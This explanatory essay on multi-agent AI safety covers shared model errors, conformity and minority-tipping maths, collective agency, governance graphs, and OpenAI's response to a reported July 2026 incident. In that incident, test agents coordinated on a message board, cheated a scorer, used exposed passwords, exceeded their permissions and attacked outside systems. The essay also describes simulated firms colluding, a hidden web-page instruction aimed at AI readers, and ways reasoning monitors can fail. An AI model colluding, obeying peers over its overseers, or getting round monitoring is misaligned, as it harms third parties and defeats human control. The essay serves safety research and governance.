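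Real models show correlations like these. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading each model's verdict on each claim from its internal activity. When they paired models from different families rather than the same family, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they used another method to read the activity, that share rose slightly.

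One method can expose some errors that models share without requiring the right answers. If two models agree both that 5 is less than 8 and that 5 is more than 8, they must share a mistake. The method misses the more worrying case, in which both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

Models can share errors without communicating. Agents that see one another's answers may also converge simply by following the majority. In August 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reported on an experiment of this kind, just published in the journal *Science Advances*. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) is an earlier version of the study.

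In the experiment, half the agents start with one option and half with another. The researchers called the options "k" and "z" because models are strongly biased toward words like "yes". At each step, a program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents' current choices, and asks it to choose an option. The agents keep no memory of earlier steps. They get no instruction to agree and no reward for doing so.

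Let m be the lead of k over z as a share of the group, so that m is 0.2 if 30 of 50 agents support k. De Marzo and colleagues found that an agent chooses k with a probability of roughly

P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The number β, called the majority force, depends on the model and the size of the group. When m is 0.2, an agent chooses k half the time if β is 0, 60% of the time if β is 1, and 77% of the time if β is 3. Every agent that switches to k increases the lead and makes the next agent more likely to choose it too. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with their neighbours.

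If β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. If it is above 1, a majority forms, but some agents keep dissenting unless β also exceeds a second threshold, about half the natural logarithm of the group's size (2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000). Even a large group soon agrees completely above this second threshold, but below it the expected time to full agreement grows exponentially with the number of agents, so in practice a large group never agrees completely.

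For most models the majority force, β, falls as the group grows, so each has a critical size beyond which full agreement becomes very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached a critical size at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The evidence for the largest groups is thin. The earlier version of the study includes only one full run with 1,000 agents, using GPT-4 Turbo, and infers Claude's result from its majority force. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024.

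The cause of the limit is unclear. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception. In its tests, agents recognised a three-to-one majority in groups of any size, but had more trouble recognising a slight majority as the list got longer. De Marzo and colleagues had found that list length made little difference to how well the models did on simple counting tasks, and concluded that the limit came from the social side of the experiment. If perception is the cause, a designer could remove the limit just by giving each agent the totals, and newer models may already have much higher limits.

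De Marzo told Öz that conformity alone can lead individually aligned agents into "collectively misaligned states". The experiment doesn't show this directly, because neither option was better, and an agent might resist a majority that was obviously wrong. There is more direct evidence from July 2026, when agents joined an attack partly because their peers were doing it, though also for their own gain.

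### How few agents can turn a group

A minority that never changes its mind may be able to manipulate a group whose members follow the majority. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, mentions work in which minorities influenced the outcome among AI agents.

The majority-following formula gives an idea of how large the minority must be. Suppose a share c of the agents always choose k, while all the others start with z and follow the formula. In a large group, the lead then settles where

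m = c + (1 − c) tanh(βm)

With β at 2, a fixed minority of 10% wins over only a few others. Once the minority passes about 16%, nearly everyone switches from z to k. With β at 3, the tipping point is about 24%. A stronger majority force therefore protects a group against small minorities, but it also makes an early mistake harder to correct, because the agents that notice it are also a small minority.

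These figures are calculations, and nobody has checked them on current models. If they are roughly right, somebody could change the position of a group of 1,000 agents with β at 2 by adding about 200 copies of an agent that never changes its own. Recruiting 200 loyal followers in a human organisation would take years and attract attention, but copies take minutes to start.

### When restraint is a disadvantage

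The agents discussed so far have had similar values. Ben Bariach and Harry Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, consider what happens when some agents are more restrained than others. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return later with a full catch. Fewer boats may turn back at the next warning.

Bariach and Law use "unruly swarms" for groups whose behaviour nobody could predict or prevent by aligning each agent separately. This is partly because aligned agents do not necessarily form an aligned group, and partly because no real environment will contain only aligned agents. Bariach and Law agree that safer agents usually make for a safer environment, but want developers to put as much effort into the conditions under which agents interact as into the agents themselves.

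The boats illustrate what Hammond and colleagues call a selection pressure. Suppose 10 of 100 agents ignore a rule and get better results. Owners notice and run more copies of the agents that seem to work best, so the ratio of rule-breakers to rule-followers is multiplied by 1.5 each month. The rule-breakers are in the majority after six months and make up about 94% of the group after a year, although no agent's values have changed.

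Agents that break rules are most likely to win where the harm falls on outsiders, as with pollution, spam or a break-in at somebody else's company. The whales, for example, can't refuse to do business with the ten boats. Trading partners can avoid an agent that has cheated them, so restraint may be the more profitable policy when dealing with them.

Some evidence suggests that competition doesn't always reduce cooperation. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, agents repeatedly chose between cooperating and acting in their own interest, and later generations could inherit the strategies that had done best. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%. But each group ran on a single model, so the cooperative agents, unlike the ninety boats, never met less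 cooperative rivals.

Norms, reputations and laws make restraint worthwhile among people. Bariach and Law compare the situation of AI agents to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live in constant conflict because nobody has the power to keep the peace. Hobbes's solution was a single sovereign. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks it more likely that a few platforms will each control their own agents tightly, with nobody to settle disputes between platforms. An agent could then follow every rule of its own platform while harming people who use another.

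### When a group counts as an agent

Emergent agency is the hardest risk factor to define. Hammond and colleagues use the term for groups with abilities or goals that their members lack, just as a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could build or plan. They imagine moderation programs on a social network that gradually shift users' political views, although each program only filters content or tries to keep people reading. They knew of no case among advanced AI agents when they wrote in February 2025, but the July 2026 incident may be one.

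Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a way to decide such cases. A group counts as an agent if people can predict its behaviour, even when somebody changes its circumstances, by treating its combined actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. The group doesn't need a leader, a plan or anything like a mind.

Their simplest example is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. In a system that heats a greenhouse, one part, the critic, might predict how many tomatoes each temperature will produce, aiming only to be accurate. The other part, the actor, sets whichever temperature has the highest predicted yield. Neither part is trying to grow tomatoes. But if a gardener replaces the plants with a variety that prefers the cold, the critic's predictions will change once it has seen some results, and the actor will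 turn the heating down. Someone could have predicted this by assuming that the system as a whole was trying to maximise the harvest.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple version of this design, the two parts together act as one agent that maximises the real reward. Analysing each part separately suggests that neither has a reason to manipulate its surroundings, but the pair does, because changing the surroundings can increase the reward.

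On its own, the definition counts even a stone as an agent. An agent that is indifferent to everything might do anything, including nothing, so a stone behaves like one. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in some circumstances.

They also show that being an agent can be a matter of degree. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each had to decide how much pollution to allow. Citizens gained from their own country's pollution and lost from the world's total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict each country's decision by treating the country as a single agent. When countries decided by median voting, the predictions had 89% less error than assuming nothing would change. When each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, the predictions had 9% more error than that assumption.

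The countries that voted behaved much like agents and those that drew lots did not, although their citizens were of the same kind. This suggests that an AI network's coordinating architecture can determine whether its members form a group agent or remain a collection of agents, even if the designers chose it only as a convenient way to make decisions.

The same test could settle whether the agents in July 2026 formed a group agent. Somebody would have to run them again under changed conditions, for example after convincing them that the scorer did not check their methods, and see whether the group as a whole dropped its research. The test would be much harder to run on a patchwork of agents with fifty owners, since no owner could change the conditions for all of them.

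### How numbers can protect

Large groups also have safety advantages. If one agent fails, another can take over, and with many agents around, others might notice when one goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely leave out the benefits of multi-agent systems, such as greater robustness.

Shared errors weaken this protection but rarely remove it. Voting worked poorly for Kohli's nine models, but disagreement among them would have been a fairly good warning of errors. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and were wrong on about 29 of these. If a person had correctly decided every question on which the models disagreed, only those 29 or so errors would have remained, compared with 282 for the best model on its own. But the person would have had to decide 681 questions.

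Choosing dissimilar models can help too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the most diverse groups of models with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right answers on nine, though some of the gains were under one question in a hundred. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer right ones per 100 questions, mainly because they more often failed to reach a majority and so gave no answer. For a group that controls something dangerous, giving no answer is usually much better than agreeing on a wrong one.

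How much having many agents protects people also depends on what one agent can do alone. Suppose each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of attempting something harmful. If any of them can carry it out unaided, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If two other agents have to approve first, and each wrongly approves one harmful request in ten, the chance falls to about 1%. If the two approvers always make the same mistakes, the chance is still only about 10%.

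Requiring several agents to approve an action doesn't prevent harm if the approvers share the flaw that led an agent to attempt it. Copies of the same model may share such flaws, so at least one approval should come from a different model, a fixed rule or a person. Approvers also can't help if an agent has its own password to a bank account or laboratory, since it can then act without asking anyone.

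## Proposals for making the whole network safe

OpenAI designed its July tests to measure one agent at a time, so no one could have predicted from the scores what 1,200 agents would do with a shared message board. Anyone who approves agents individually faces the same limit. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) states that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default." Also testing every pair in a group of 1,200 would take another 719,400 tests, because N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Even then, testers would miss any failure that needs three or more agents, such as a false majority.

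### What a test of the network would vary

A better test would run whole groups of agents and vary four things. The first is the number of agents, since a group of 50 may conform where a group of 1,000 does not. The second is the mix of models, because two models that have each learned their own country's traffic rules can still block the road when they meet. The third is communication. Testers should run the same agents with no channel, with an official one, and with shared storage that nobody meant for messages. The fourth is how long the agents work. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents that could work for longer were more likely to join the board, so a short test might have looked reassuring.

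Four group sizes, five mixes of agents, three kinds of communication and three durations make 180 conditions to test. If a group fails in 1% of runs, ten runs will miss the failure about 90% of the time, and testers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Running every condition 300 times would take 54,000 runs, some of them with thousands of agents, so in practice testers would have to guess which conditions are dangerous.

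The members of a real network also change after the test. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want people and specialised AI systems to keep attacking the network while it operates, looking for faults in groups as well as in single agents. If they found a serious one, the operators would halt the agents involved, fix the fault and recertify the agents.

### Four layers of defence

*Distributional AGI Safety* deals with the risks of a general intelligence that forms from many agents. Testing is only part of the plan, in which Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards because they expect some to fail.

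The first layer is the design of a controlled online market in which agents trade services. The second sets minimum standards for each agent. An agent must resist manipulation, for example, and authorised people must be able to stop it and any work it has passed to other agents. In the third layer, people and software monitor the market for dangers that its designers did not foresee. The fourth applies laws, technical standards and insurance from outside.

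The main mechanisms address different failures, and each depends on an assumption that could prove false.

| Mechanism | Failure it addresses | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation: agents reach the outside world only through guarded channels | Agents escape, or outsiders manipulate them | The operators know about every channel |
| Incentives: safe conduct pays, and harm to others costs money | Careless agents win because they are cheaper | Someone can measure the harm, and agents cannot easily trade elsewhere |
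| Reputation and deposits: cheats lose business and money | Agents cheat their trading partners | A cheat cannot start again under a new name |
| Audit: a tamper-proof record of what agents did | Nobody can trace harm to its source | The record is complete, and someone can interpret it |
| Circuit breakers: software slows or halts trading | Agents set off a runaway feedback loop | Unusual activity appears before the harm does |

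Incentives are the hardest of these to get right. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a small tax on each interaction. At one cent per message, an agent that sends a million messages to probe for weaknesses would pay €10,000, while an ordinary job with 20 messages would cost 20 cents. They also suggest charging agents that fill a shared database with repetitive text, which makes it harder for others to search, with a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant.

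This second charge could discourage the independent checking that networks need. If three agents independently check a recycling rate and get the same figure, two of their entries look redundant and could be charged for. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that each kind of problem would need its own measure of useful information.

They think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because its operators can regulate visible transactions without understanding a mind. Kaplan made a similar argument for his votes and audits. Hidden messages between agents are a problem for both arguments.

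### One purchase through the layers

Suppose a pharmacy chain's purchasing agent offers €400 for a forecast of next winter's demand for flu vaccine.

Before either agent can trade, the market gives it an unforgeable identity linked to its legal owner. The forecasting agent has registered as a data analyst, so it can read the chain's sales figures but cannot place orders. It has a good record from earlier jobs and puts down a €2,000 deposit, which it will lose if an independent overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. A smart contract, a program that pays automatically when its conditions are met, holds the €400. The contract also limits the computing power the forecaster may use and bars it from accessing patients' names.

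The forecaster looks up last year's infections, and one web page contains a hidden instruction for any AI reader to send the sales figures to a stranger. The market's filter should remove this instruction. If the filter misses it, the forecaster's training should lead it to ignore the instruction. If that fails too, software outside the model should block the transfer, because the forecaster has no permission to send sales figures to anyone but the chain.

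The forecaster delivers its estimate of 240,000 doses. A smart contract cannot assess whether a forecast is sensible, so an AI judge reads it and approves the payment. Monitoring software checks the deal against thousands of others for signs of collusion, such as money that moves in a circle. A person at the chain approves the vaccine order because the order has effects outside the market. If the forecast proves badly wrong, investigators can use the record to find out why, and an insurer or court can decide who pays.

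All of this could work as planned and the network could still fail. Suppose twenty chains buy forecasts from twenty sellers whose agents run on the same base model, which underestimates demand after a mild winter. The AI judge runs on a similar model and finds every forecast reasonable. Each purchase passes, and the country runs out of vaccine in November. To prevent this, someone would have to look at all twenty purchases together and know which model the sellers' agents ran on.

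### When one cause disables several layers

Tomašev and colleagues say their layers will be robust enough if the layers fail in "largely uncorrelated" ways. If each of four layers misses 10% of dangerous actions, and they fail independently, only one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all four. But suppose 2% of dangerous actions exploit a weakness that all the layers share. Then at least 2% get through, about 200 times as many, even though each layer still misses only 10% when tested separately.

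This happened in a simple form in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every use of tools. The July tests also ran without the instructions and the reviewing model that protect its public products. Several safeguards were therefore missing at once because the agents were in an internal test.

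AI models could become another common cause of failure. In the proposed market, they would judge contracts, filter messages, look for collusion and carry out test attacks. OpenAI likewise expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Tomašev and colleagues want independent organisations to supply the judges and test them strictly. That would help against bribery and sabotage, but Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

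The market's central infrastructure is a third weak point, because identities, reputations and the audit record all depend on it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful company, or the patchwork AGI itself, could take control of it and turn off the safeguards or use them as weapons. They want the people in charge to remain accountable but leave open how to ensure this.

### Rules with penalties

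Pierucci and colleagues build on Google DeepMind's proposal but expect capable agents to ignore any rule that exists only in their training or instructions. They want to make breaking the rules unprofitable, whatever an agent's goals are.

Their main tool is a governance graph, a public diagram of the standings an agent can have and the events that move it between them. In one version, an agent that breaks a rule gets a warning, then a fine and then a suspension if it continues. Good behaviour restores its standing. A program called the Oracle looks for violations in observable evidence, such as prices and logs of agents' actions. Another program, the Controller, applies penalties, but only those listed in the graph.

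The simplest graph has two standings, active and suspended, and needs about three settings, but it treats a slightly odd price the same as a cartel. The version with warnings and fines needs at least 18 settings, so it is harder to adjust and check. Pierucci and colleagues don't think one design will suit every purpose. A warning may be enough for a first pricing offence but could come too late for a harmful post that is already spreading.

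If an agent gains G by breaking a rule, the chance of detection is p, and the penalty is S, an agent that cares only about profit has no reason to break the rule when

p × S ≥ G

If collusion earns a firm $300 and the Oracle detects it one time in four, the penalty must be at least $1,200.

People often follow rules out of conscience or concern for their reputation, even when nobody is watching. Pierucci and colleagues doubt that AI agents have reliable equivalents, and conclude that agents need formal penalties all the more. If they are right, though, nothing restrains an agent that expects to escape detection.

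Pierucci and colleagues claim that their method has a large advantage over testing agents in pairs, because designers check the graph only once and the work of monitoring then grows in proportion to the number of agents. This is too optimistic, because the gain from collusion (G) and the chance of detecting it (p) can change as the network grows. A thousand agents may gain far more from collusion than two would, or find ways to hide it, so a penalty that was once high enough may become too low.

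### A market with two firms

In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a governance graph in a simulated market. Two AI-run firms repeatedly decided how much of two products to make, with prices set to fall as total output rose. The firms could not send each other messages, but they could see up to 30 rounds of past results. Without any rules, they often divided the market, each concentrating on a different product.

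The researchers compared this with a written ban on collusion and with a governance graph that could fine a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits. They ran each arrangement 90 times.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion on a scale from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

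The written ban did almost nothing to reduce collusion, and two firms running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The graph reduced collusion for all six combinations of models. It rarely did so by deterrence alone, since the firms received at least one warning or other penalty in 81 of the 90 runs. Firms that ran on different models colluded about as much as firms that ran on the same model, which weakens the case for Drexler's idea of preventing collusion by using different models.

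The result is weaker than it looks, because the Oracle penalised firms for specialising and for dominating a product, and the researchers used the same two signs to measure collusion. The firms also received notices advising them to diversify. They could therefore improve their score by making some of each product, whether or not they competed harder. Average total profits fell from about $79,800 to $66,800, which may reflect more competition, but fines caused some of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

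The researchers also consider only two firms, which is barely a network. They leave larger groups and direct communication between firms, the conditions that mattered most in July, to later work.

Penalties also deter only agents with something to lose. Some of the July agents thought they would fail whatever they did, so the threat of a lower score would not have stopped them. Agents that trade outside the market pay no fines. If taxes, deposits and safety checks raise prices inside the market by 15%, customers who don't suffer the harm will be tempted to buy elsewhere.

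To address this, Tomašev and colleagues hope customers will pay more for certified agents. They also want insurers to refuse cover to unsafe agents, and governments to agree on common standards so that dangerous ones have no safe haven. These measures could keep respectable companies in the market, but they would do less about a group like the one in July, which never set out to trade with anyone.

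### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI responded mainly by containing its agents and watching them more closely. It blocked the test on July 20, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the internal model behind most of the attack.

The agents had reached the internet through a shared service that let them install software. This is an example of what Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. Agents are useful only if they can affect the world, but every connection that lets them do so is also a possible way out. OpenAI removed the service from the environments where its research models run code. It also put two separate sets of network controls around high-risk work, so that an agent would have to break through both to escape.

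日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI had gone further and was training its frontier models offline, automatically stopping a job if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet. This should also prevent agents from meeting on other people's websites. Techzine's *AI model development needs a security fix, but how?* reports that AI agents had also used a German site, DseWiki, to share answers to another test, and that this became known only months later.

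Isolation does little to hinder agents that can work offline. The Navier–Stokes agents, for instance, had a stored copy of the internet. But an agent that orders vaccines needs a live connection to a supplier. Tomašev and colleagues would have a person approve such actions, but they admit that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. A market that handles a million deals a day would need more than 2,000 full-time reviewers if each deal took a minute to check. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with narrow uses that are easy to control, and using them to learn which connections are safe.

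OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Software now checks the reasoning and actions of its stronger models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The company estimated in August that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

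Agents can do a lot in an hour, and in July one of them suggested a way to cheat within that time. OpenAI can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, so the slowest step is deciding to give the order. People can also decide wrongly, as staff did when they let the test continue after the June 27 alert (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdowns for severe cases, and plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate an alert.

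Monitoring an agent's written reasoning can also fail because that reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The July agents were unusually open about what they were doing, but if developers train models not to write down plans to cheat, later agents may be less open without being more honest.

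### Teaching agents whom to obey

OpenAI's changes to training address the causes more directly. The company now rewards models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, none of which the July test rewarded.

The company is also building exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. An agent trained this way should have ignored the "GO" message in July, which came from an agent of equal rank. It would also be less likely to join in when its peers attack a company.

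The lesson has to be precise, however, because agents must trust some messages to work as a team, but anyone who gains access to the official channel can exploit agents that trust everything in it. Refusing instructions is also not enough, since many agents joined the attack because the board offered useful information. An agent that refuses all orders from its peers can still use a stolen password that one of them has posted. OpenAI says it is also training models to stay within their permissions when they come across exposed passwords or persuasive peers, but it has not yet published results showing how well this works in large groups.

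*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that OpenAI confuses treating the symptoms of misalignment with reducing it. This is a fair objection to OpenAI's finding that agents behaved far better with the instructions and software of its public products. The agents' underlying tendencies may not have changed, and the bad behavior could return wherever somebody leaves those safeguards out. The new training is meant to change the tendencies themselves.

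### Pauses and outside checks

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were a response both to the Hugging Face attack and to its worries about the hacking abilities of Astra, a forthcoming model that had no part in the attack. Its largest planned training run remained on hold after the two weeks ended.

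Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had strengthened its isolation only weeks earlier, in August, but those changes had evidently left gaps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers the safeguards that followed the second pause.

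Between the two announcements, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A safety case for a network would be harder to write, since it would have to cover groups of agents that form without permission.

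Outsiders have gained more access to OpenAI since the summer. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research (2026) had six days at the company, and their work did not cover how the agents later broke into its own systems. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. This is an improvement on a six-day visit, but an assessor inside one company sees only that company's side of any dealings with agents elsewhere.

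A regulator could look at several companies at once. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, and on December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over agents until a company releases them, which would have been too late in July.

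### Responsibility among many owners

In the vaccine example, the shortage involved twenty pharmacy chains, twenty sellers of forecasts, the developer of their base model and the supplier of the AI judge. Each could say it had acted reasonably. The market's records would identify all of them but would not show how much of the harm each caused. Tomašev and colleagues admit that even with a single agent, it is hard to trace an outcome to particular actions.

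One proposal takes company law as a precedent. A court can hold a firm liable as a single body, without dividing the blame among its employees, and lawmakers could create something similar for groups of agents. But a patchwork of agents that nobody founded lacks a firm's directors, money and entry in a public register. Its membership may also change every hour, so a court would first have to decide which agents belonged to it.

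Insurance could compensate victims without settling that question. Tomašev and colleagues propose that insurers charge more for riskier agents and refuse to cover the worst, which would also give owners a reason to be careful. Shared errors make insurance difficult too. Suppose 10,000 owners each have a 1% chance per year of causing €1 million of damage. If their agents fail independently, the insurer pays about €100 million a year and seldom much more. If the agents are copies that all fail together, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and €10 billion about once a century, which few insurers could survive.

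One company owned all the agents in the July attack, which should have made responsibility easier to assign. But the agents had used passwords that other people had left exposed, an unprotected application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and previously unknown flaws in software from Hugging Face and another supplier. According to Techzine, nobody appeared to have sued, so no court had been asked to decide how to divide responsibility among the parties involved.
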